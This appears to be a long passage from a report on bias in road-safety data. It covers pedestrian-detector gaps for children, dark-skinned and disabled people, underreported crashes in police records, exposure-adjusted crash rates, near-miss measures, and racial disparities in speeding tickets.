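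Li and colleagues checked whether the imbalance between adults and children affected their result by discarding up to four fifths of the adults from the test images. The gap barely changed, but they left the detectors unchanged, so the check doesn't show whether imbalance in the training data matters. BDD100K's labelled training images contain 3.5 times as many light-skinned people as dark-skinned people, so Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of errors on dark-skinned people during training. Precision at the strict overlap threshold improved for both groups, but the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. Reweighting reuses the same 789 people, however, so this result doesn't show what effect adding thousands of new people would have.

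Small size in the image is a more likely explanation for why detectors miss children. A child 1.1 metres tall standing 20 metres away looks as tall as a 1.65-metre adult at 30 metres, so a detector that needs a minimum number of pixels will find the child later, when the car has less room to brake. Li and colleagues showed that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they did not run the decisive test of comparing children with adults whose boxes were the same height. If size is the cause, more photographs of children at the same distances may help less than sharper cameras or models built for small objects.

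Other gaps have remained when studies excluded people who appear small in the image. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, and every gap between postures ran in the same direction as before. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) also excluded small figures, then searched three driving and railway datasets for combinations of traits with unusually high error. In two, one with many night scenes and one with greyish images, the recurring traits were occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour. In the third, RailSem19, which has brighter images, the most notable trait was age.

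Poor light and bad weather make detection harder, but they do not always make it more unequal. In the final version of Li's study, rain raised the average miss rate from 17.9 to 29.1 per cent for adults and from 39.2 to 50.6 per cent for children, about 11 points each. The children's rates in rain are all multiples of 5 per cent, so the rain images probably included only about 20 children. Only 277 of the 4,077 images in these datasets whose weather the annotators could judge showed rain, and hardly any showed fog or snow. Wilson and colleagues found that their detector did better on dark-skinned people at night, but with 15 people this is very weak evidence. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the same study for a 2.8-point disadvantage in low light, but that figure covers all hours.

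If darkness is the problem, developers need more night images or sensors that work in the dark. Li and colleagues suggest brightening images and raising their contrast before detection. This might reduce the night-time gap for women, but it would probably do little for children, whose gap was 18 points or more at every contrast level. Detectors that use thermal images also need balanced training data. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which such detectors generalised poorly because their training data was imbalanced.

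Annotation errors can create or hide a gap. Box-drawing rules can also affect the results. Boxes in BDD100K often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while those in MS COCO, a general image collection, usually do not. This may explain some of why, under the strict overlap requirement, the same type of detector had a skin-tone gap of 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K.

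Wrong group labels usually make a gap between groups look smaller. The 2025 search for weak spots used a model called CLIP to label each pedestrian, and 60 examples per trait were checked. On RailSem19, the label "young" was right only 42 per cent of the time, and "adult" 97 per cent. Suppose a detector misses 40 per cent of children and 10 per cent of adults. With these labels, it would appear to miss 22.6 per cent of children (0.42 × 40 + 0.58 × 10) and 10.9 per cent of adults, so the 30-point gap would look like less than 12 points. The search method corrects for this only approximately. More images labelled the same way would not remove the distortion, but more accurate labels on the existing images would reveal it.

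### Disabled pedestrians

None of these tests reports a miss rate for wheelchair users or other disabled people. Li and colleagues left out disability because they thought annotators could not identify it consistently in images from a car's camera. That is plausible for many disabilities, but much less so for wheelchair use.

The best-known case comes from Moura (2022), *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, which presents it as anecdotal evidence. Moura recounts how a researcher tested a model on images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive on, into her. One person and one model cannot establish a failure rate, but the case shows a kind of failure that tests on walking adults would not find. The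 large effect of hidden legs in Khoshkdahan's study gives some reason to expect trouble with people whose outline below the waist is unusual, but that study did not label wheelchairs.

In the brief, Moura asks for datasets that include people with many types of disability and for disabled people to take part in audits. Moura also warns that collecting more data can expose people who already face excessive surveillance, and opposes replacing real images with synthetic ones.

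### From research detectors to deployed vehicles

The detectors in the fairness tests judged one camera image at a time, whereas a self-driving car sees a pedestrian in many successive frames and may also have lidar and radar. Misses in successive frames are correlated, because a child who is small, dark against the background or half hidden in one frame is usually so in the next. If a detector missed a child in 40 per cent of frames, the chance of missing her in ten frames running would therefore be higher than the roughly 1 in 10,000 expected from independent misses. Lidar does not fully make up for this, since small objects return few laser points. The nuScenes scoring rules leave out some of the hardest cases, because they exclude objects that return no lidar or radar signal.

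Ma and colleagues caution that detection scores do not reflect the safety of a whole vehicle, which also depends on tracking, forecasting and planning. A car that slows down for any unidentified object could have a large detection gap between groups but little difference in injuries, and a car that detects two pedestrians equally well could still yield to only one. Outsiders cannot easily check for either case because manufacturers' software is proprietary. The miss rates above are therefore poor estimates of anyone's risk of being hit. The gap for children is the most likely of the demographic gaps to persist in some form in whole vehicles, because it appeared in all eight detectors that Li tested and because children are small targets for every sensor.

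## Which crashes never reach police records

When a car hits someone, the crash usually becomes data only if a police officer files a report. Cities rank dangerous streets mainly from these reports, and crash-risk models are trained on them. The reporting rate is the share of events of a given kind that reach a given dataset. As with the pedestrian camera in the first section, the ranking becomes inaccurate when this rate varies from street to street. The rate can also vary with the vehicle and the victim.

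### From the street to the database

A crash usually enters police records only if someone reports it. For the *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked people in 2009 and 2010 about their recent crashes. The survey covers 2,299 crashes and estimates that 29.3 per cent went unreported. The usual reasons were that the damage (53.3 per cent) or the injuries (16.0 per cent) seemed too slight. Only about 2 per cent mentioned having no insurance or valid licence, or fearing arrest, though people may not admit such things to an interviewer.

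For a crash to reach police records, an officer has to attend and file a report. In *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal*, Khadka, Parkin and colleagues (2022) measured how many crashes were lost at each step by training six shopkeepers beside a highway to log every crash within view for a year. The shopkeepers logged 110 crashes and saw police attend 46 of them, but 33 of those 46 were missing from the police files. The researchers think attended crashes go unrecorded when the parties settle the dispute between themselves.

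Most US states also do not require a report for a crash without injuries if the damage is below a set amount. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists thresholds from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, while Pennsylvania goes by whether a vehicle needed towing. A crash that causes $1,000 of damage can therefore be recorded in Arizona but not in Hawaii, and a model trained on both states' records could learn that Hawaii has fewer minor crashes. Official road statistics also generally leave out crashes on private land. In the telephone survey, 40 per cent of unreported damage-only crashes happened in a car park or driveway, compared with 14 per cent of reported ones.

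Even when police record a crash, the officer has to judge how badly people are hurt, usually without medical training, and write down where it happened. A wrong severity code can leave a serious injury off a map of serious injuries, and a missing location leaves the crash off every map. Hospitals judge injuries better but seldom record the street, so hospital records can reveal crashes missing from police data but often can't show where they occurred.

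### US estimates by severity

Blincoe and colleagues estimate that the United States had 14.2 million crashes in 2019 and that 53.2 per cent of them never entered police records. That share is much lower for crashes with more severe injuries.

| Outcome | Share missing from police records |
|---|---|
| Vehicles in damage-only crashes | 59.7% |
| Minor injuries | 33.9% |
| Moderate injuries | 27.2% |
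| Serious injuries | 6.3% |
| Severe and critical injuries | 0% |
| Deaths | 0% |

The telephone survey gave a much lower estimate of the unreported share of damage-only crashes, 35.6 per cent. Interviewers asked whether anyone had told the police, but telling them does not always produce a report. Blincoe and colleagues also used insurers' records, which contained many more damage claims than the survey implied.

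The injury figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. They reuse reporting rates based largely on the 2009–10 survey, which asked for details of the respondent's own injuries but not those of other people in the car. To account for them, Blincoe and colleagues multiplied the unreported rates by 1.51 and assumed that their injuries were like the respondents'. The zero for severe and critical injuries is also uncertain, because the survey found only 77 unreported injury crashes of any kind, too few to measure a rare outcome. In San Francisco, a quarter of the most badly injured patients had no matching police report.

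Comparisons between automated and human drivers have to allow for these missing crashes. An automated car's sensors can log every scrape, whereas a benchmark for human drivers may come from police records. Suppose a company logs 4 crashes per million miles and police record 2 per million for human drivers. The automated cars appear to crash twice as often, but if police records include only 46.8 per cent of human crashes, the true human rate is about 4.3. The adjustment also has to match the severity of the crashes. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 31.9 per cent of injury crashes are missing, so the police-recorded rate for those should be divided by 0.681. Dividing by 0.468 would overstate the human injury crash rate and make the automated cars look safer by comparison. National estimates may also be wrong for the city streets where the automated cars operate.

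### San Francisco's police and hospital records

Record linkage matches entries that describe the same event in two datasets. Soltani, Schwarcz and colleagues (2022), in *What is counted counts*, linked San Francisco's police crash reports for 2013–2015 to ambulance and hospital records from Zuckerberg San Francisco General, the city's only top-level trauma centre. Their software compared the sound of names, birth dates, sex, travel mode, dates and streets to calculate how likely it was that two records described the same person. The police list had 11,403 injured people and the hospital list 10,223. Only 4,415 people were on both, so the two lists together covered 17,211.

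| Travel mode | Hospital records | With a police match | Police records | With a hospital match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 2,273 | 61% | 2,470 | 56% |
| Motorcyclists | 1,149 | 54% | 1,051 | 59% |
| Motor vehicle occupants | 4,031 | 38% | 5,951 | 26% |
| Cyclists | 2,393 | 34% | 1,760 | 46% |
| Other or unknown | 377 | 15% | 171 | 33% |
| All | 10,223 | 43% | 11,403 | 39% |

The share of hospital patients who can be matched to a police record estimates the police reporting rate among people hurt badly enough to reach that hospital. Injury severity explains some of the differences between modes of transport, since police are more likely to attend when someone is badly hurt. But after Soltani and colleagues adjusted for severity, the odds of a match were still lower than those for pedestrians by 63 per cent for cyclists, 47 per cent for vehicle occupants and 33 per cent for motorcyclists.

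Some unmatched patients were in crashes that police did record. The California Highway Patrol, not the city police, records crashes on the city's freeways, and the researchers left out reports that people filed later at a police station. The software also matched records only if both lists gave the same travel mode, so a cyclist whom a hospital clerk coded as "other" could not be matched. Soltani and colleagues suspect that such errors are most common for cyclists and motorcyclists.

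Patients who appeared only in hospital records were more often male (65 vs 50 per cent), Hispanic (26 vs 14 per cent) or Black (15 vs 12 per cent) than people who appeared only in police records. But hospitals and police record race differently, since patients can often state their own while officers judge by eye. Among the 4,415 people on both lists, the hospital recorded 20 per cent as Hispanic and the police recorded 16 per cent. If officers undercounted Hispanic people to the same extent in the police-only group, the true Hispanic share of that group would be about 17 per cent rather than 14.

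A comparison within the hospital's own records avoids this problem. By Soltani and colleagues' counts, 37 per cent of Hispanic patients and 39 per cent of Black patients had a police match, compared with 45 per cent of both white and Asian patients. The figure was 46 per cent for women and 42 per cent for men. Differences in coding cannot explain the racial gap of 6 to 8 percentage points, but travel mode or severity might explain some of it, because these counts adjust for neither. The researchers also suggest that people who fear or distrust the police may avoid reporting, but they had no data on anyone's reasons.

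The linked records also show how well officers judge injuries. Doctors rate the worst injury in each region of the body and add the squares of the three highest ratings, and a total above 15 counts as critical. Among 2,757 non-fatal injuries with both a medical score and a police code, 212 were critical, and officers had coded 75 of those (35 per cent) as less than severe. Officers coded 501 injuries as severe, of which only 137 were critical, but this is partly a matter of definition, since a broken leg can be severe and still score well below 15. The critical injuries that officers under-coded are more worrying, because a map of severe injuries based on police codes would leave out a third of the critical ones.

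Of the 367 patients with critical or fatal scores, 90 had no matching police record. This is hard to reconcile with the federal estimate that no such injuries go unreported, even if some of the 90 were hurt in freeway crashes or had police records that the matching missed.

Ambulance records gave a crash location for only 18 per cent of the patients missing from police records. The city used the linked data to update its high-injury network, the small share of streets where most severe and fatal crashes are recorded, but it could not place the other 4,737 patients on any street.

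### Estimating the injuries on neither list

Some injured people appear in neither police nor hospital records. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, estimates their number from the overlap between two lists. If the hospital's patients are a fair sample of everyone injured, the share of them known to police, 4,415 of 10,223, is also the share of all injured people known to police. Dividing the police total by that share gives

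N = 11,403 × 10,223 / 4,415 ≈ 26,400.

The two lists together contain 17,211 people, so about 9,200 would be on neither.

This calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Severity alone breaks that assumption when both lists include badly hurt people more often. Suppose 1,000 people are injured, 200 of them badly, and each list independently includes 80 per cent of the badly hurt and 20 per cent of the rest. Each list then has 320 people, and 160 are on both. The formula gives 320 × 320 / 160 = 640 instead of 1,000, because badly hurt people make up most of the overlap and make both lists look more complete than they are.

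Travel mode has a similar but smaller effect in San Francisco. Applying the formula to each mode separately and adding the results gives about 28,000. Pooling the modes lowers the estimate because pedestrians and motorcyclists are relatively likely to be on both lists.

Relying on one hospital biases the estimate because its patients are not a random share of the injured. With a random share, the hospital list and its overlap with the police list would shrink in proportion, leaving the estimate unchanged. But ambulance crews take the worst injuries to San Francisco General, and police are more likely to record those, which pushes the estimate down. The estimate is pushed up by people who report a crash but go to a different hospital, such as a driver with a sore neck who wants to claim on her insurance, because they lengthen the police list without adding to the overlap. Missed matches between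 the lists also push it up. The figure of 26,400 is therefore rough, and the direction of its overall error is unknown.

Bhatti, Razzak and colleagues (2011), in *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries*, decided against the method for a similar reason. They studied a 196-kilometre road running out of Karachi, Pakistan, but all the hospitals in their data were in the city, so people hurt at the far end were less likely to reach one. The police list had 143 people and the hospital list had 661, with only 14 on both. The formula would have given about 6,750 injured people, compared with the 1,214 found in police, hospital and ambulance records combined. A third of the police entries had no name, which would have hidden some true matches.

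### Cyclists and pedestrians

Police miss injured cyclists more often than injured pedestrians in San Francisco, Sweden and US national data. The gap in recording between cyclists and car occupants is far wider in Sweden than in San Francisco. *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City* (Björnstig, Bylund and Björnstig, 2017) compared police statistics with records from Umeå's hospital, which treats nearly everyone injured in the area. Police had recorded 61 per cent of the car occupants injured on public roads in 2013 (148 of 242) but only 8 per cent of the cyclists (33 of 420).

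A third of the injured cyclists had more than minor injuries, compared with 9 per cent of car occupants, and cyclists took up 58 per cent of the hospital bed days for all vehicle injuries. Only 5 per cent of injured cyclists had collided with a four-wheeled motor vehicle, while 15 per cent blamed an icy road and others hit potholes or kerbs. A cyclist who falls alone has no driver to blame and little reason to call the police. A model trained on police records would therefore miss many of the places where the city could prevent injuries by clearing ice or repairing the surface.

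In the US, *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* (Swedler, Ali and colleagues, 2024) compared NHTSA's police-based figures with national hospital data and found that the police figures missed about 37 per cent of non-fatal injuries to cyclists and 16 per cent of those to pedestrians. The sample ran from birth to age 39, so these rates do not describe children alone. The paper mentions the comparison only among its limitations and does not show the data behind it, so it is better evidence that police figures undercount these injuries than of how large the undercount is.

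For pedestrians the evidence is mixed. In San Francisco, police had records of 61 per cent of injured pedestrians in the hospital data, compared with 38 per cent of vehicle occupants. The Swedish study's table implies that police recorded all 17 pedestrians hurt on public roads, which is the basis the study uses for cyclists and car occupants. Its published figure for pedestrians, 59 per cent, is slightly below the one for car occupants, but it is a share of all 32 injured pedestrians, including 15 hurt off public roads. The sample is very small, but it does not suggest that Swedish police overlook pedestrians.

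In Nepal, police files included 44 per cent of the known crashes between a vehicle and a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, but only 18 per cent of those between vehicles and 4 per cent of those involving a single vehicle. Khadka and colleagues suggest this may be because police look for an offender when there is a victim. The 44 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on only 18 crashes.

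On the Pakistani road, by contrast, pedestrians made up 3.5 per cent of the injured people in police records and 12.7 per cent of those in hospital records. For motorcyclists, the shares were 4.2 and 30.6 per cent. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that poorer road users avoided the police because legal proceedings were slow and expensive. The hospitals' location may also explain some of the difference, if pedestrians and motorcyclists are more common near Karachi than further out. Police records for this road were very incomplete for all road users, and included only 23 per cent of known deaths and 11 per cent of known injuries.

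In the US telephone survey, 49 per cent of injured pedestrians said the crash had gone unreported, compared with 10 per cent of injured drivers. The pedestrian figure comes from only 53 people, and its margin of error runs from 30 to 68 per cent. The survey also counted anyone who said they were injured, while the San Francisco and Swedish studies counted people who sought treatment. Police may record most pedestrians who end up in hospital but few of those with minor injuries.

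### The dispute over neighbourhoods

Two studies of emergency calls reach different conclusions about whether police records miss more crashes in some neighbourhoods. *Observed Disparities between 911 Calls and Crash Reports* (Calma and Jackson, 2021) found that police data in Washington, D.C., were missing more of the crashes reported to 911 in mostly Black areas. *Equitable Estimation of Accurate High Injury Networks (HINs) for Vulnerable Road Users* (Pande, Majumdar and Kantorowski, 2026) found no significant effect of neighbourhood demographics in San Francisco.

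From mid-April to the end of July 2025, Pande and colleagues collected collision calls from PulsePoint, an app that shows live emergencies. When they compared the calls with the city's crash database by time and place, 48 per cent had a match. The city database covers only crashes with injuries, so a crash that only dented a bumper would have no match. Some calls may also not have involved a crash, so the other 52 per cent were not all crashes that police failed to record.

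The share of calls with a match ranged from 60 per cent in the Mission police district to 41 per cent in Bayview. In the researchers' preferred model, only population density had a significant effect, and the odds of a match rose by about 53 per cent for every extra 10,000 residents per square kilometre. The district rates also fit density better than income. Bayview includes some of the city's poorer areas, but so does the Tenderloin, where 51 per cent of calls had a match.

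The study is weak evidence that race has no effect. Its summary reports that income, race and education were not significant, but none of the models of matching that it presents includes race. They do include income, but the estimate is imprecise. The odds of a match in a neighbourhood with household income $100,000 higher could plausibly be anywhere from 36 per cent lower to 22 per cent higher. With less than four months of calls, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The two cities may also differ in where their Black residents live or in how their police respond to calls.

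Results for areas can also differ from results for people. Suppose police everywhere record 40 per cent of crashes that injure Hispanic people and 50 per cent of those that injure others. Police would then record 47 per cent of injury crashes in an area where 30 per cent of the injured are Hispanic, and 45 per cent in an area where half are. The 10-point gap between the two groups of people becomes a 2-point gap between the two areas, which is too small to detect reliably with a few hundred calls. The census also describes the residents of an area, while the people injured on its streets may live elsewhere.

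Conversely, if officers in one district file fewer reports for all victims alike, more of its crashes will be missing from police records. A study that compared individuals only within each district would find no gap, but residents of that district would still be under-represented in the city's data.

The studies also measure losses at different stages. A study of 911 calls cannot detect people who never called, but hospital linkage can. The telephone survey suggests that some of the ethnic gap arises at this early stage. Among people whose crash led to medical costs, 72 per cent of Hispanic respondents said it had been reported to police, compared with 91 per cent of others. The survey found no significant difference by income or sex. The ethnic difference could be partly chance, because the survey report describes only the significant results from many such comparisons, but the San Francisco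 hospital data show a gap in the same direction. Hispanic people could therefore be less likely to appear in police records even if officers responded identically to every call.

The choice of remedy depends on whether density or race explains Bayview's low match rate. More patrols might help if officers are slower to reach spread-out districts, but they could make reporting worse if residents avoid the police. Under either explanation, a high-injury network based on police reports would make Bayview's streets look safer relative to the Mission's than they are, unless Bayview's unmatched calls were mostly for minor crashes.

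## Crash rates, near misses and traffic tickets as measures of danger

Even if police recorded every crash, crash counts would be a poor guide to danger, because they depend on how many people use a street as well as on how dangerous it is. Parents might drive their children along a six-lane road with no pavement and half a mile between crossings, and older residents might stay on their own side. If nobody walks there, no driver will hit a pedestrian, and a model trained on the crash counts will rank the road among the safest in the city for walking.

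### Crash rates and exposure

Exposure is the amount of travel during which a crash could happen, such as miles walked or street crossings made. A crash rate allows for it:

crash rate = crashes / exposure

For motor traffic, exposure is usually the number of vehicles per day multiplied by the number of days and the length of the road. For people crossing a street, it can be the number of crossings. Suppose people cross a high street 5,000 times a day and a ring road 200 times a day, and a city has five years of crash records for both.

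| | High street | Ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings in five years | 9,125,000 | 365,000 |
| Pedestrian crashes | 10 | 2 |
| Crashes per million crossings | 1.1 | 5.5 |

The high street ranks first by count, but the ring road ranks first by rate. The count is a good estimate of where people are getting hurt now, which a city needs to know to prevent as many injuries as possible next year. The rate is a better estimate of the risk to one person crossing, which matters more to a parent deciding whether a child can walk to school.

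The crash rate is undefined for the road that nobody uses, because both crashes and crossings are zero. Where only a few people walk, the rate is defined but very unstable. If the ring road had 20 crossings a day and the same risk per crossing, the expected number of crashes in five years would be 0.2. Most such roads would have no crashes and a rate of zero, but a single crash would raise the rate to 27 per million crossings.

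Avoidance also changes who crosses the street. Suppose drivers hit fit adults 4 times per million crossings and older people 12 times per million. If both groups cross equally often, the overall rate is 8. If the older people stop crossing there, the rate falls to 4, and the street looks twice as safe even though it hasn't changed. The new rate is accurate for the fit adults but much too low for the older people.

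### Why pedestrian rates are unreliable

Cities rarely know how much people walk on a particular street. Most permanent counters record vehicles, travel surveys contain too few walking trips to describe a single street, and phone data have the gaps described earlier. The International Transport Forum's *Artificial Intelligence in Proactive Road Infrastructure Safety Management* (2021) suggests that wearable devices could record pedestrian exposure, but adds that only the more tech-savvy people use them. Ziakopoulos and Yannis (2024), in *Key Artificial Intelligence and Digitalization Solutions Towards Vision Zero in Road Safety*, warn that researchers can easily assume a dataset is unbiased because it covers one dimension in detail, such as types of road user, even though it has no exposure data.

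Undercounting walkers makes a crash rate look too high, which is the opposite of the effect of undercounting crashes. Suppose a phone panel includes 10 per cent of the walkers in a poor district and 20 per cent in a rich one. An analyst who assumes 15 per cent in both will overstate the poor district's crash rate by half and understate the rich district's by a quarter. If police also record fewer of the poor district's crashes, the two errors may partly cancel, but the analyst can't tell by how much.

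Dividing by exposure also assumes that twice as much travel brings twice as many crashes. *Traffic volume and crashes* (Høye and Hesjevoll, 2020) pooled 521 crash models from 118 studies and found that crashes rise with traffic volume to the power of 0.875. Doubling the traffic therefore increases crashes by about 83 per cent and lowers the rate per vehicle by about 8 per cent.

That figure is for motor traffic. For walking, researchers call the same pattern "safety in numbers", and it has several possible explanations. Drivers who often see pedestrians may expect them and slow down. People also cross in groups, so one driver who stops protects several of them. And people may choose to walk where it is already safe, in which case the crowd is a result of the safety.

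To allow for this, analysts can write

crashes = a × exposure^b

where a stands for the danger of the street itself and b for how quickly crashes rise with use. An ordinary crash rate sets b to 1. The high street has 25 times as many crossings as the ring road and 5 times as many crashes. If b is 0.5, a 25-fold difference in crossings should produce exactly a 5-fold difference in crashes, so the two streets are equally dangerous and the gap between their rates comes entirely from the number of walkers. If b is 0.875, the ring road is still about 3.3 times as dangerous. The ranking thus depends on b, which is hard to estimate for walking because the exposure figures are poor. Random errors in those figures also tend to make the estimate of b too low.

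### Near misses

Crashes are rare, so a street's recent count depends heavily on chance. The International Transport Forum points out that authorities often redesign a junction after an unusually high number of crashes, when the number would probably have fallen anyway. Near misses, which traffic engineers call conflicts, happen far more often, and a sensor can record them without a police report. Using conflicts to measure danger relies on the premise, stated in *HERMES* (2026), that conflicts and crashes have related causes.

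Engineers mainly use two measures, which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines as follows.

- Time-to-collision is the time left until two road users collide if neither changes course or speed. A car doing 15 metres a second, 20 metres behind a van doing 5, has a time-to-collision of 20 / (15 − 5) = 2 seconds.
- Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the place where their paths cross and the other arriving there. If a pedestrian steps clear of a lane and a car passes the same spot 0.8 seconds later, it is 0.8 seconds.

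A pedestrian and a car can cross paths without ever being on a collision course, so time-to-collision could miss the event. *PRISA* (2026) therefore recommends time-to-collision for rear-end conflicts and post-encroachment time for crossing conflicts.

What counts as a conflict also depends on the threshold. Jackai, Tezong Feudjio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 studies in *Conflict-Based Models for Real-Time Crash Risk Assessment* and found time-to-collision limits ranging from 0.5 to 3 seconds. The same junction might therefore have hundreds of conflicts under one study's limit and a handful under another's. The reviewers could not pool the results statistically, partly because the studies had no standard outcome measure.

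### How well near misses predict crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested whether conflicts could predict crashes at five signalised intersections in Leeds. They simulated the traffic with a driving model that its developers had trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. They then fitted a statistical curve to the shortest times-to-collision and extended it to zero, where a conflict becomes a crash.

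Averaging the results of five simulation runs gave a predicted number of crashes a year within the 95 per cent interval around the police figure at all five intersections. Pooling the runs before fitting the curve gave a prediction within the interval at three. This is a lenient test, because the five sites had only 17 recorded crashes in three years and the intervals are very wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen within all five. Counting the simulated drivers' own crashes worked much worse, and implied 47,304 crashes a year at one intersection. The study covered only crashes between vehicles.

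Data on hard braking are easier to collect on a large scale. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's records of hard braking in September 2025 with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Eighteen times as many road segments had hard braking as had reported crashes. In both states, segments with more hard braking per mile driven had higher crash rates, after adjustment for road type, ramps and lanes. One merge between two busy Bay Area freeways had over 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate was more than 70 times the average for California freeways.

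However, the link was much stronger in Virginia than in California. A doubling of the hard-braking rate went with a crash rate about 17 per cent higher in Virginia and about 1 per cent higher in California (the coefficients on the logarithm of the braking rate were 0.23 and 0.02). With about 100,000 road segments in the California data, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. The braking data were also recorded after the crashes, so the study shows that hard braking and crashes tend to occur in the same places, but does not test whether hard braking predicts later crashes.

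Hard braking is best supported as a measure of danger for rear-end crashes. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight signalised intersections, which found that hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with those crashes. This makes sense because a driver who brakes hard in a queue is narrowly avoiding a rear-end crash or risks causing one behind.

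Counts of near misses, like counts of crashes, need to be adjusted for exposure, such as the volume of traffic. La Grotteria, Santi and colleagues (2026), in *The Harsh Truth*, mapped 3.4 million episodes of harsh braking and acceleration in Milan, recorded by an insurance group's on-board units over six weeks of 2023. The number of episodes peaked during commuting hours, but the rate per unit of traffic peaked at night, especially at weekends. A city that scheduled patrols by count would therefore favour commuting hours over weekend nights, when the rate was highest. The researchers could not get crash records, so they could not check either measure against injuries.

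### Whose near misses the sensors record

Google's braking data came from cars using Android Auto, its in-car phone system, while the driver was following directions. Like other connected-vehicle data, they under-represent older cars, and they leave out people driving a familiar route without directions. Pedestrians and cyclists appear only indirectly, when a driver brakes for them. The International Transport Forum warns that relying heavily on motor-vehicle data can lead analysts to neglect the dangers to pedestrians and cyclists.

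Braking can be a sign that a driver has seen someone. In Milan, streets with more pedestrian crossings and bus stops tended to have more harsh events. Some of these may have occurred because drivers stopped in time for a pedestrian. A driver who never notices the pedestrian does not brake, so the unit records nothing before the collision.

Cameras at junctions record pedestrians and cyclists, but only where a city has installed them, and detectors miss children more often than adults. No sensor can record near misses on a street that people avoid. Hard braking is a reasonable early sign of where cars will collide with each other, but it usually understates the danger to pedestrians and cyclists, most of all on streets they avoid.

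### Speeding tickets and race

Insurers and employers want to know which drivers are dangerous, and often use traffic tickets as a proxy. A driver gets a ticket only if she breaks a rule and an officer decides to stop her and write it up:

P(ticket) = P(offence) × P(ticket | offence)

A ticket is fairly good evidence that its recipient broke the rule. But ticket counts are a fair way to compare groups only if violations are equally likely to lead to a ticket in each group.

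Stop records alone cannot show whether racial disparities in traffic stops result from bias. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) examined more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 US states. After adjustment for age, sex, place and year, police stopped Black drivers more often than white drivers, and Hispanic drivers less often, relative to each group's share of the driving-age population. But population is a poor measure of exposure, since groups may differ in how much, where and how fast they drive, and according to the study the disparities are not necessarily the result of bias.

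Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, published in *Science*, used phone locations to measure how fast people drove. They took locations recorded every ten seconds from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida between 2017 and 2020, and calculated speed from the distance between consecutive locations. They matched drivers to state ticket records by licence number and the time of the stop. For each ticket, they looked for the moment that had prompted it, favouring locations where the speed limit matched the limit on the police record. Across 19.4 million location records, minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and paid 23 to 34 per cent more in fines. Since the two gaps are so similar, and the study estimated both across all driving,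 the extra fines probably reflect more tickets rather than larger fines per ticket.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of stops with population, but it rests on only about 1,400 tickets, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). Lyft drivers also have a reason to avoid tickets and speed less than others, so the gap may differ among ordinary motorists. The researchers had to infer race with a model that used drivers' names, addresses and profile photos. They trained it on drivers who had stated their race when registering to vote. Random mistakes in the inferred race would make the gap look smaller, as with mislabelled pedestrians.

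Aggarwal and colleagues found no significant difference between white and minority drivers in accidents or repeat offences, and concluded that officers acted on prejudice rather than a belief about who was dangerous. This explanation is less certain than the ticket gap itself, because a sample with so few tickets could miss a moderate difference in reoffending.

### The veil-of-darkness test

Few researchers can measure the speed of drivers whom police did not stop. *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops from Behind a Veil of Darkness* (Grogger and Ridgeway, 2006) proposed a test that needs only stop records. The test assumes that officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race after dark. Analysts compare stops at clock times that are light in summer and dark in winter, because different people are on the road at noon and at midnight. Suppose that around 7 pm, 300 of 1,000 stopped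 drivers are Black in daylight and 250 of 1,000 are Black in darkness. The odds that a stopped driver is Black are then 0.43 in daylight and 0.33 in darkness, a ratio of about 1.29. A ratio above 1 suggests that police stop more Black drivers when they can see a driver's race.

The test assumes that the mix of drivers and the way they drive are the same in daylight and darkness. *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Tests of Racial Profiling* (Kalinowski, Ross and Ross, 2021) objects that Black drivers who expect unfair treatment may drive more carefully when officers can see them. Suppose 100 Black and 300 white drivers speed in darkness and police stop a tenth of each group, making 10 and 30 stops. In daylight, 20 of the Black drivers slow down and police stop an eighth of the remaining 80, making 10 stops again. White drivers still account for 30 stops, so the ratio is exactly 1, even though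 police now stop Black speeders at a rate 25 per cent higher than white speeders.

Kalinowski and colleagues found signs of this behaviour. Black motorists made up 13 per cent of those in fatal crashes overall, and their share was 1.5 percentage points lower in daylight than in darkness at the same time of day. Among the faster drivers whom police stopped in Massachusetts, Black drivers' speeds, measured as a percentage of the limit, were 11 to 12 points lower in daylight, while White drivers' speeds did not change. The researchers then modelled drivers and police to estimate what the test result would have been if nobody had adjusted their driving. The ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.22 in East Tennessee, from 1.09 to 1.17 in West Tennessee and from 1.38 to 2.74 in Massachusetts.

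The corrected ratios depend on the model and are less certain than the change in speeds. But if Black drivers are more careful in daylight, the test clearly understates discrimination, and a ratio of 1 does not show that police treat drivers equally.

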